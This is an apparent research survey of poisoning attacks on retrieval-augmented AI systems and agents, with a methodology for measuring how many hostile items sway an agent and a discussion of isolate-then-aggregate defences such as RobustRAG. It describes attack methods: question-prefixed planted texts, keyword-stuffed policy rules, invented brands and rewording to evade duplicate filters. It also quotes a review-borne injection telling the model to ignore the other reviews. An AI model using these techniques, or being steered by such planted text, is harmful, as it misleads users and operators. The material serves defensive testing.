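In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) chose a false answer to each question and planted five short texts supporting it in pools of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. Each planted text began with the question itself, which made the search rank it highly, and continued with about 30 words presenting the false answer as fact. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, read the five best matches for each question and gave the false answer to between 91% and 99% of the questions, depending on the pool.

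The attack worked best when the text contained both the question and the false statements. Texts that only repeated the question filled every place, but the model gave the attacker's answer at most 6% of the time. Texts with only the false statements filled 48% of the places in one pool, where the success rate fell from 97% to 69%, and 36% in another, where it fell from 91% to 57%.

Reading more texts weakened the attack but did not stop it. When the model read 50 texts, five of them hostile (about 10% of the context), the attack succeeded 41% of the time. An agent that could search repeatedly before answering gave the attacker's answer to between 52% and 72% of the questions.

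In a small pool, too, a hostile entry can be retrieved far more often than its share would suggest. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated military system that directs drones and ground vehicles. For every command, the system retrieves the three most relevant of 60 policy rules. The researchers added one rule packed with words common to many commands, such as "gate", "drone" and "perimeter". This rule made up 1.6% of the rule base and would have appeared in about 5% of random selections of three, but the system retrieved it for 17 of 20 commands (85%). With five hostile rules (7.7% of the base), an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were hostile, and adding more made little difference. The researchers counted an attack as successful once a hostile rule reached the model, so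 the 85% doesn't measure how often the model's decisions changed.

On the open web, the attacker needs a page that ranks well, and pages on sites where anyone can post often do. For *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected search results for 225 kinds of product and local service in China. At least 52% of the top-ranked pages came from forums, blog platforms and similar sites, compared with about 19% of the pages ranked fourth to tenth.

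### Hostile passages that the model reads but does not repeat

A hostile item can enter the context without changing the answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports attacks on a system that answers questions about UK building rules, such as the required width of an escape stair. The search returned the hostile passage every time, even with only one per question. But with five per question, the attack succeeded on only 33 of 150 questions, or 22%.

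Different scoring explains part of the gap between this result and the 91% to 99% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zou and colleagues counted any answer that contained the attacker's text as a success, even if it also gave the correct answer. He counted a success only if the correct value was missing. The wrong answers were hard to spot because accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points under attack, while the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points.

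An attack's effect should also be measured against how often the model gives the target answer without it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on Mistral 7B. With no attack, the model gave the target answer to 19% of the questions in one set. A single hostile passage raised this to 80%, an increase of about 61 points. On a second set, one passage raised the rate from 5% to 72%. Five passages raised it to 98% or more on both sets.

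### One, three and five hostile passages out of ten

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly varied the hostile share of the context. In their test, POTEMKIN, five agents judged 150 claims from a public fact-checking collection. Each agent received ten passages, of which one, three or five were hostile. The table shows how often the agents' verdicts were wrong.

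| Model | No attack | 1 of 10 hostile | 3 of 10 hostile | 5 of 10 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| All five | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

Most of the increase in the error rate came while the hostile passages were still a small minority. The first one added 32 points, the next two together added 16, and the last two together added only 2. An operator who tested this system only at a hostile share of 50% would not learn that a share of 10% raises the error rate nearly two thirds as much.

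Results varied widely between models. Qwen2.5 72B was close to its highest error rate after one hostile passage, while DeepSeek V3 kept getting worse up to five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made fewer errors with five than with three. All five models date from 2024, so the way errors changed as hostile passages were added is more useful than the error rates themselves.

### Agents that decline to answer

The POTEMKIN error rates exclude every run in which the agent declined to give a verdict, which can distort them in either direction. Suppose an agent gets 40 of 100 claims wrong, an error rate of 40%. If it instead declined to judge 30 of the claims it got right, its error rate would rise to 57% (40 of 70) with no additional mistakes. If it declined to judge claims it would have got wrong, the rate would fall, which might explain part of Claude's improvement.

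Some newer models often decline to answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tested six models against five kinds of poisoning attack on two question sets. GPT-5 mini declined to answer in 88% to 97% of cases and gave the planted answer in 3% to 10%. Four small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, rarely declined. On one question set, they gave the planted answer more than 70% of the time in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and attack. On the other, they gave it 42% to 69% of the time, and many of their remaining answers matched nothing the attacker had planted.

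Under one attack, GPT-5 mini gave the planted answer in 6.4% of all cases, which was 94% of the cases it answered. It was the most resistant model in Cui and Liu's test, but it would have appeared to be one of the most vulnerable if they had excluded abstentions, as Zhan and colleagues did.

The test of OpenClaw add-ons showed that a model that declines too readily is of little use. In tests of seven combinations of three defences on the building-rules system, six met the target for a low attack success rate, but those with a layer that checked answers against their sources did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the attacked questions. That layer also reduced accuracy on clean documents by up to 74 points. An attacker who only wants to keep a true warning from the user succeeds if the agent declines to answer.

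### Invented brands in shopping advice

Luo and Chen's test, FORGE, measures recommendations instead of facts. For each of 225 products and services, they saved ten real web pages and asked a model for its five best recommendations. They then replaced the most prominent brand on some of the pages with an invented one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. An attack succeeded if the invented brand appeared in the answer. When it appeared, it was almost always as a recommendation, and in 57% of successful attacks it came first. With unaltered pages, no invented brand appeared in any of 275 answers.

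When the researchers altered the top three pages, the success rate across 12 models ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral 3, with an average of 42.7%. They also tested six open models on 45 electronics products, varying the number of altered pages and always starting from the top of the search results.

| Altered pages out of 10 | Qwen3.6 27B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ministral 3 | Average of all six |
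|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 9% | 27% | 13% |
| 2 | 9% | 24% | 49% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| 5 | 27% | 44% | 78% | 50% |
| 7 | 36% | 40% | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 44% | 73% | 98% | 78% |

This curve climbs much more steadily than POTEMKIN's. A single altered page succeeded only 1% to 4% of the time unless it was the top result. Altering the second and third pages along with the first raised the average success rate from 13% to 36%, a far larger effect than those pages had alone. Apparent agreement between pages seems to matter here, as it did in SearchGEO.

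Reasoning made the attack more successful against the two small models that Luo and Chen tested with and without it, raising the success rate by 18 points for Qwen3.5 9B and by 9 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. Models that noticed the invented brand and rejected it had reasoned about six times as long as models that accepted it, so a little reasoning may be worse than either none or a lot. Models also made up support for the brand. Claude Opus 4.7 described an invented screen protector as frequently recommended in technical communities, a claim that appeared on none of the altered pages.

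A model's tolerance in one test poorly predicts its tolerance in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand in 49.8% of its answers in FORGE but never recommended the attacker's product in SearchGEO. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model in FORGE and the most easily swayed in SearchGEO. The type of hostile page explains some of this difference. When Luo and Chen replaced whole pages with invented reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell to 24%, the lowest of the 12 models, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose to 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may recognise fake reviews well but often miss a single changed name in a real one.

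### False conclusions in research reports

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a single hostile document usually influenced a deep-research agent's report, even though these agents read far more than ten pages. They gave 100 research tasks to two open agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. For each task, they wrote documents supporting a specific false conclusion and added them to what the agent could retrieve. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent endorsed the false conclusion in its report.

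No report did so without the planted documents, but 54.7% did with one document. The rate was 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three, 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five. The number of documents had more effect on Gemini Deep Research, which kept its normal access to the web. Its rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then stayed between 50% and 56%.

Unlike in FORGE, the position of the planted documents in the search results hardly mattered. The average success rate stayed between 64.5% and 66.2% whether they came first, last or spread throughout. An agent that reads all of its results and takes notes may be less likely to favour the first. Timing mattered much more, with success rising from 40.5% when the documents arrived before the research began to 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report, when no searches remained that could weaken the false claim.

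Source type had a large effect too. The same false conclusion succeeded 61.0% of the time when presented as an academic paper, 53.0% as a blog post, 44.0% as a news article and 37.5% as a social media post. Attributing the conclusion to an obscure institution instead of a prestigious one lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2% for the open agents, and from 54% to 8% for Gemini Deep Research.

The agents' models could detect the false documents. Before the experiment, five models with access to web search, including all three that ran the agents, had checked each document, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that all five judged misleading. Kawada and Kellis found the same gap between checking a claim and relying on it.

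### The curves beside a majority vote

The table lists the experiments that varied the number of hostile items or the number of items read. The last four columns show how often the attack succeeded with zero, one, three or five hostile items. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Models | Items read | Measured outcome | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | 5 | Attacker's answer | – | – | – | 91–99% |
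| Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | 50 | Attacker's answer | – | – | – | 41% |
| *Prevented is Not Protected*, first set | Mistral 7B | Top matches | Attacker's answer | 19% | 80% | – | 100% |
| *Prevented is Not Protected*, second set | Mistral 7B | Top matches | Attacker's answer | 5% | 72% | – | 98% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Five from 2024 | 10 | Wrong verdict | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Luo and Chen | Six open models | 10 | Invented brand among five | 0% | 13% | 36% | 50% |
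| Zhu and colleagues | Two open agents, three models each | 10 per search | False conclusion endorsed | 0% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemini Deep Research | Own searches plus planted documents | False conclusion endorsed | – | 27% | 54% | 50–56% |
| Majority vote, honest items unanimous | None | 10 | Wrong majority | 0% | 0% | 0% | Tie |

The outcomes differ too much for us to rank the systems. For example, adding a brand to a list of five is easier than reversing a verdict. But we can compare how the outcomes changed as the hostile share grew. In most cases, the agents changed most with the first hostile item or the first few, whereas a vote would stay the same until the hostile share was large and then flip.

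Disagreement among the honest passages can't explain a difference this large. By the flip-share formula, a hostile share of 10% overturns a majority only if no more than about 56% of the honest items support it. With nine honest passages and one hostile one, that means the honest ones split five to four. POTEMKIN's agents could have been counting passages only if the honest ones were split almost evenly on about a third of the claims.

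A more likely explanation is that many of the honest items were silent on the point in question, like the 499 kettle reviews that never mentioned the warranty. Suppose only a share a of the honest items address the question, all of them correctly, and each hostile item carries as much weight as w of those. The two sides are then level when

flip share = a / (a + w)

If every honest item addresses the question and all items have equal weight, the threshold is 50%. If only a third of the honest items address the question, it falls to 25%. If each hostile item also counts double, it falls to 14%, so two hostile items out of ten are enough to exceed it. These values are invented, but some of the false conclusions in the deep-research study concerned methods or events that do not exist, so honest pages were unlikely to contradict them.

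Hostile items can carry extra weight because the attacker writes them to answer the exact question, in whatever style works best, which varies by task. POTEMKIN's agents were wrong most often when the hostile passages read like neutral news reports (54.8%), and less often when they sounded academic (42.4%) or like rumours (36.9%). In the deep-research study, however, academic papers worked better than news. Honest writers who express uncertainty may be at a disadvantage. Zhan and colleagues found that agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims worded cautiously, compared with 6.8% of the same claims worded confidently.

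Hostile items can shift an agent's judgment even when they are accurate. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, planted accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent had received. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average across 12 pairings of model and test, and by as much as 17.3. Fact-checking each item would not have stopped this attack. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) describes how repeated reviews that contain no facts about a product can also distort a shopping agent's ranking.

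The model's own knowledge works in the other direction. If it counts for as much as b extra honest items among the n that the model reads, the formula becomes

flip share = (a + b/n) / (a + w)

When b/n is larger than w, the result exceeds 100%, so no number of hostile items among the n is enough. Something like this happened in FORGE, where Qwen3.6 27B left the invented brand out of 56% of its answers even when it was the most prominent brand on all ten pages. Counting the pages would have put that brand first every time.

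As in SearchGEO, this protection was much weaker on some subjects than on others. With the top three pages altered, the attack's average success rate was 22.8% for phones and computers but 81.7% for restaurants. The models accepted the invented brand more often in categories where they differed more on which real brands to recommend (the correlation between agreement and attack success was −0.65). Those categories also tend to have more competing brands, so it is hard to tell whether weak knowledge or divided evidence made the attack more successful.

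Counting pages would have been no safer for restaurants, because honest reviewers don't agree often enough for a vote to be useful. In the average set of ten pages, about nine different restaurants were the most prominent on at least one page. The most popular real one usually led on only two, so an invented restaurant on three pages would win. Luo and Chen tried a stricter rule that accepted a brand only if it appeared on at least four of the ten pages. It removed about 90% of the invented brands but also 52% to 73% of the legitimate recommendations, depending on the model.

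### Newer models

None of these curves includes a GPT-6 model. The closest evidence comes from Bi and colleagues, who tested agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, against many planted pages. On one measure of robustness, scored from 0 to 2, Opus averaged 0.82 and Sol averaged 1.02. A defensive prompt raised these scores to 1.83 and 1.55, but it lowered scores for usefulness on legitimate requests from 1.69 to 1.42 for Opus and from 1.74 to 1.59 for Sol. The averages combine three attack environments, so they show that both models remained vulnerable but not how many planted pages it took to sway them.

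A similar prompt backfired in FORGE, where Luo and Chen told the models to be wary of unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims that several sources supported. The attack's success rate rose by 10.5 points on average, and by 30 or more for four of the six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7. One possible reason is that these models had only ten fixed pages, several of which agreed on the invented brand, so the corroboration they found came from the attacker's pages. The agents in Bi and colleagues' test could run further searches. A warning may therefore help an agent that can look for independent evidence and harm one that can't, although the two tests also differed in their models and attacks.

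## Testing the tolerance of a particular agent

A published flip share applies only to the agent, task and kind of attack tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had very different results in SearchGEO and FORGE. Operators who want a figure for their own agent have to measure it, which a small team can do with a set of items it trusts and a few thousand runs.

### Deciding what counts as a shift

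The team starts by choosing one judgment and the smallest change in it that would do harm. For a yes-or-no verdict, that is a switch to the opposite answer. For a star rating, it might be a fall of 0.3 stars, if that is enough to drop a product from the recommendations. Refusals need their own category, because they can help or harm the user.

The team also has to choose a contamination model, which specifies what the attacker knows and where the hostile items enter. If the honest items are public, the tester should be allowed to read them before writing the hostile ones. If the agent searches before it reads, the tester should plant hostile items in the search pool and log which items reach the model, so that the results include the hostile share of both the pool and what the model reads.

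Some judgments have no correct answer to compare with. *When Models Disagree* (2026) examines LLM readings of 1,260 public comments on a US food-assistance rule and notes that people who evaluate such readings often have to choose among several reasonable interpretations. A tester can still measure how far the hostile items shift the agent's output from what it produces without them.

### Measuring the agent with no attacker

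An agent's verdict can change from one run to the next even when its input stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers 50 times each on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. Each model gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the tasks, but on 28% of the tasks it departed from its majority verdict more than a fifth of the time. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and varied which one came first, so some of this variation may come from the order rather than chance.

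Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, but its outputs can still vary between runs when temperature is set to zero. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

The team therefore needs a reference verdict for each clean pool, based on the majority of several runs. In Yagubyan's data, it took an average of 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. Fewer runs may be enough on other tasks. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, when Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to refuse harmful requests, a single run matched the 20-run majority 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95% of the time. The team can then run each clean pool once more and measure how often the verdict differs from the reference. An attack has to shift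 verdicts more often than this background rate. The team should use the live agent's exact prompt throughout, since Yagubyan found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

The baseline should also show whether the agent can report a split the team already knows, such as 70 favourable reviews out of 100. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built long inputs from short labelled texts and asked models about totals, such as which label was most common. Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Giving four of the models the correct label for every text raised their scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so these models had more trouble finding and adding up the items than understanding them.

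Longer inputs make this worse. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy on questions that require combining information from many documents fell from 92.6% at 32,000 tokens to 59.6% at 200,000. At the longer length, that model would be wrong about two times in five even without an attacker. The newest models may do better, but the team should measure the baseline at every length it plans to test.

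When the output is a summary, the team also needs to know whose views it covers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of this. The researchers asked 300 people in the United States about each of ten topics, such as tariffs and tipping. They then had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 of the answers on a topic, three times for each setting. A small model trained on human ratings scored each summary from 0 to 1 against every opinion in its input. Average scores improved until the input reached about 100 opinions, then levelled off.

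The summaries covered unusual opinions less well. Across the ten topics, opinions that differed in meaning from the rest scored about 0.036 lower on representativeness, compared with a gap of about 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. In a larger set of 1,000 answers about tariffs, the gap reached 0.08 for people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them. These gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with people's, but the comparison with random groups suggests that the gaps are real. Summaries that play down unusual views may play down a few honest warnings as well as a few hostile items.

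These scores don't show whether a summary gets the proportions right. It could mention every view and still describe 45% of respondents as "most". The team can check this by building pools with known splits, such as 55%, 70% and 90% in favour, and asking the agent for the percentage along with its summary.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a team adds 5, 10 and then 20 hostile items to 50 honest ones, and the agent's verdict shifts more often each time. The number and the share of hostile items both rose, so the team can't tell which mattered. To find out, it needs to repeat the test with a different number of honest items, such as 200. It can then compare 10 hostile items among 50 honest ones with 40 among 200, which keeps the share the same, and with 10 among 200, which keeps the number the same. The team should focus on small numbers of hostile items, including a single one, because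 the first hostile item caused the largest shift in many of the agents in earlier experiments.

The tester should also write the hostile items as exact copies, as paraphrases of one text, and as texts that reach the same conclusion with different details, styles and supposed authors. A duplicate filter removes most of the risk if only the exact copies shift the agent's judgments, but almost none if the texts that look independent shift them just as much.

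Unless the team shuffles the items in every run, it may measure the agent's preference for a particular position rather than its tolerance of junk. On 21 of Yagubyan's 29 tasks, GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer it saw first. The opinion-summary researchers found no consistent effect of position in lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, but they tested only two models. If the live agent always reads the newest items last, the team should also test that order, because an attacker can time submissions to exploit it.

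Hostile items also lengthen the input, which could itself impair the agent's judgment. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance on maths, coding and question answering fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. A control with the same volume of harmless items separates the effect of length from the effect of hostile content.

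For simple retrieval, competing content seems to matter far more than length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one sentence with a code number in a long text and asked small open models for the code. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the rest of the text was neutral, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu instead filled the space with sentences in the same format as the hidden one, some of which gave a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

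The type of filler also matters. On a general-knowledge test, neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, but blank space lowered it to 36.0%. For an agent that reads reviews, the most realistic filler is more genuine reviews, provided they don't change the correct verdict. These reviews could have the same split of opinion as the original pool, or discuss only something irrelevant, such as delivery.

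### How many trials the test needs

To compare two shift rates, p₁ and p₂, the team needs roughly this many trials in each condition:

trials per condition = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives a two-sided test a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. It takes about 430 trials per condition to distinguish a shift rate of 5% from one of 10%, and about 72 to distinguish it from one of 20%.

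If no verdict shifts in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because an agent with that rate would show no shifts in 100 trials about one time in 20. For other numbers of trials without a shift, the corresponding limit is three divided by the number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% with the same risk of error takes 299 trials without a shift.

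These figures assume independent trials, but repeated runs on the same pool are not independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs on each of 43 pools, or 430 runs in total, have an effective sample size of only 78. Adding pools is therefore usually better than repeating runs.

The team can still use each pool in every condition. Comparing the attacked verdict with the clean verdict from the same pool removes much of the variation between pools. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, uses this approach by comparing systems question by question. It also calculates standard errors that allow for related results and runs each configuration three times.

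### Letting the tester adapt

A defence that stops familiar attacks may fail against new ones designed to beat it. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US standards agency, describes prompt-injection tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on others they had set aside, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. They needed separate tasks because an attack might succeed only on the examples used to refine it.

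Repeated attempts also help the attacker. On five malicious tasks, NIST's average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 more recent frontier models and found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with little time should therefore develop attacks against the most robust version of the agent.

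Those attacks used instructions, but a tester can adapt volume attacks in the same way. The tester can reword the items if the operator merges duplicates, or use more accounts if the operator limits items per account.

Withstanding a powerful attack is also more convincing evidence of robustness. Suppose an attack would succeed 90% of the time against a vulnerable agent and 10% against a robust one. Suppose also that, on a fixed set of prompts, the vulnerable agent fails once in 1,000 times and the robust one once in 2,000. By Kaur's calculation, one failure of the attack is then as much evidence of robustness as about 4,400 clean results on the fixed prompts. An attack that works equally well on both agents provides no evidence. The team should therefore try its attacks on an agent it knows to be weak. If they fail there too, their failure against the agent under test is little evidence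 that it is robust.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A retailer's agent reads every review of a product and always answers yes or no to whether most customers recommend it. For each of 430 products, the team collects 50 reviews from verified buyers, 35 of them favourable. It runs the agent 11 times on these reviews alone and takes the majority answer as the reference verdict. It then adds unfavourable reviews written to look independent, shuffles the order and runs the agent again.

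| Hostile reviews added to 50 honest ones | Hostile share | Verdicts that shifted, out of 430 | Shift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 17 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 35 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 88 | 20.5% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 232 | 54.0% |
| 15 | 23.1% | 347 | 80.7% |
| 20 | 28.6% | 398 | 92.6% |

Adding 20 harmless reviews about delivery shifts 4.4% of the verdicts, so the extra length explains almost none of the effect. The team plots the points, sees that they rise steadily, and fits an S-curve:

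log-odds of a shift = −3.18 + 20 × hostile share

Because the agent's answers vary from run to run, the team reports the share of hostile reviews at which half of the verdicts shift. This is where the log-odds are zero, at 3.18/20, or 15.9%. The team then refits the curve many times on products drawn at random from its sample, with repeats allowed, which gives a 95% interval of 15% to 17%. A majority vote on the same reviews would hold until the hostile share reached 28.6%, so the agent is considerably easier to sway.

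Shifts in half the verdicts may be far too many for an operator who relies on them. On the same curve, one verdict in ten shifts at a hostile share of 4.9%, or only two or three hostile reviews. A test with 50 products would probably have missed this, since it would have found about four shifts with two hostile reviews, compared with two when there were none.

The team then repeats the test with 200 honest reviews per product, 140 of them favourable. Adding 40 hostile reviews, again a share of 16.7%, now shifts 71% of the verdicts, and adding ten shifts 31%. If only the share mattered, these figures would be about 54% and 10%. Ten hostile reviews shifted 54% of the verdicts in the earlier test, so both the share and the number matter for this agent. The share needed to shift half of the verdicts falls to about 10%. The share needed to flip a majority vote stays at 28.6%, so the agent does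 even worse by comparison on products with many reviews.

Finally, the team returns to the smaller pools, varies how it writes the ten hostile reviews, and tests a defence that merges identical texts.

| How the team writes the ten reviews | Shift rate without the defence | Shift rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 33% | 6% |
| Paraphrases of one review | 46% | 44% |
| Independent-looking reviews | 54% | 54% |

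A tester who tried only exact copies would conclude that the defence had almost solved the problem.

### Results that mislead

An agent that never reads the hostile items will look robust. In POTEMKIN, Llama 3 seemed to avoid traps built from fake academic papers, but Zhan and colleagues found that it had used the tools enough to encounter a trap in only eight of its 450 runs, and it was caught in seven of those eight. The team should check the logs and treat a run as untested if the hostile items never reached the model.

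Leaving out refusals can reverse a comparison between models. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5.2 looks better if we count only the questions each model attempted, but out of all the questions, it answered about 17% correctly and GPT-5 about 37%.

A tolerance figure also means little without the margin, because even a plain vote count's flip share depends on it. Verdicts on nearly even cases are also the most likely to change by chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when a judging model called Jev made five repeat passes, the only verdicts that changed were those where its average probability was within ten points of 50%. The team should test both narrow and wide margins and report the results separately, because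 an average over all pools mostly reflects which pools the team chose.

A good result on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on another, even when the same researchers built both. When Zhan and colleagues tested five newer models with half of the passages hostile, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest error rate, at 26.3% of the claims it judged. But on their other test, it entered 58% of the fake-paper traps, more than GPT-5.2 did.

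A result can also fail to carry over to new examples of the same task. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on the wider population are less certain, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on that population. The retailer's interval accounts for this added uncertainty only if the 430 products tested are a fair sample of what the retailer sells. If they are all kitchen appliances, the 15.9% figure may not hold for medicines or toys. Even for kitchen appliances, it may no longer hold once the operator changes the model or the prompt.

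## Reading items separately before combining them

In the POTEMKIN test, one hostile passage among ten raised the agents' error rate by 32 percentage points. The agents read all ten passages at once, so the hostile passage could change how the model interpreted the other nine. An operator can prevent this with isolate-then-aggregate, a design in which the model reads each item, or each small group of items, in a separate call and a fixed rule combines the outputs. A hostile item can then affect only the output of the call that reads it.

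Reading items separately limits prompt injections as well as false claims. Suppose a review tells the model to ignore all other reviews and report that the kettle never leaks. The model sees only that review, so the instruction can at most produce one "no leak" reading. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the attacker could have achieved the same by writing an ordinary favourable review. Separate reading also removes repetition bias, because the model never sees the same claim twice in one context. But if one party sends 40 copies of a review, the rule that combines the readings will still receive 40 votes.

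### RobustRAG step by step

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built the first system of this kind with a formal guarantee for free-text answers. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from texts that a search has returned.) Their system, RobustRAG, takes the ten best-matching passages for a question and works in four steps:

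1. It divides the passages into separate groups. By default, each passage forms its own group.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. Ordinary software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count.
4. The software drops the rare keywords and sorts the rest alphabetically. The model then writes the final answer from the question and these keywords, without seeing the passages again.

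Counting keywords gets around the problem that "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. In the default settings for short answers, a keyword survives if its count reaches

threshold = min(0.2 × number of answers other than "I don't know", 3)

If all ten passages produce an answer, the threshold is two. A single hostile passage that names Mount Fuji gives "Fuji" a count of one, so the word never reaches the final step. Two hostile passages could add any word to the list by both using it. A higher threshold would stop them, but it would also remove words that only a few legitimate passages contain.

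The threshold falls to one when only five passages produce an answer, and below one when fewer do. This keeps the list from being empty when most passages are irrelevant, but it also lets a single hostile passage through. Separate reading therefore offers little protection against a claim that comes from one hostile item and that no honest item contradicts. An operator could require at least two or three agreeing readings, but would then lose every true fact that only one item reports.

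Xiang and colleagues also built a version for longer texts. At each step, it takes each possible next word and adds up the probabilities from the separate readings. A probability can't exceed one, so a hostile passage can raise a word's total by at most one.

### What the certificate guarantees

For a given question, RobustRAG's certificate is the lowest quality the final answer can have when an attacker controls a stated number of passages. It holds whatever those passages contain, even if the attacker knows every detail of the system.

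An attacker can choose among infinitely many texts, but a text affects the final answer only by changing which keywords survive. If the attacker adds one passage, keywords that have already reached the threshold still survive, because an extra passage can't lower their counts, and keywords that are two or more short still fail. The attacker therefore controls only the keywords that are one short. Xiang and colleagues run the final step on every combination of those keywords and record the worst answer. If there are more than 15 such keywords, they treat the question as having no guarantee.

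The calculation requires clean passages and the correct answer, so it measures the system on test questions and can't show whether a particular live answer is reliable. The table gives results for ten passages, one of them hostile. The biography rows show scores out of 100 from a judge model, and the other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | Undefended, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed under attack |
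|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, short answers (Natural Questions) | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5, short answers (RealtimeQA) | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3.5, short answers (Natural Questions) | 58.8 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
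| GPT-3.5, biographies | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

A guarantee of 34% means that on 34 of 100 questions, no hostile passage of any kind can make the answer wrong. Real attacks did much less damage than the guarantee allows for. With Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy was 38%, but it answered 72% of questions correctly under either a prompt injection or a planted false claim. The undefended model's accuracy fell to 5% under the prompt injection and 16% under the false claim.

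RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy is much closer to its accuracy without an attack on multiple-choice questions than on other tasks. For multiple-choice questions, it skips the keywords and takes a majority vote among the listed options. An operator who can phrase a question so that each reading picks from a fixed list will usually get a stronger guarantee.

### How many hostile items an isolated vote survives

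For a plain vote, we can derive the tolerance from the margin. Suppose an agent reads ten honest reviews one at a time. Eight readings say A (the kettle leaks), one says B (it doesn't) and one gives no answer, so A leads by seven. As in any vote count, each added B cuts the lead by one, and each A that the attacker turns into a B cuts it by two:

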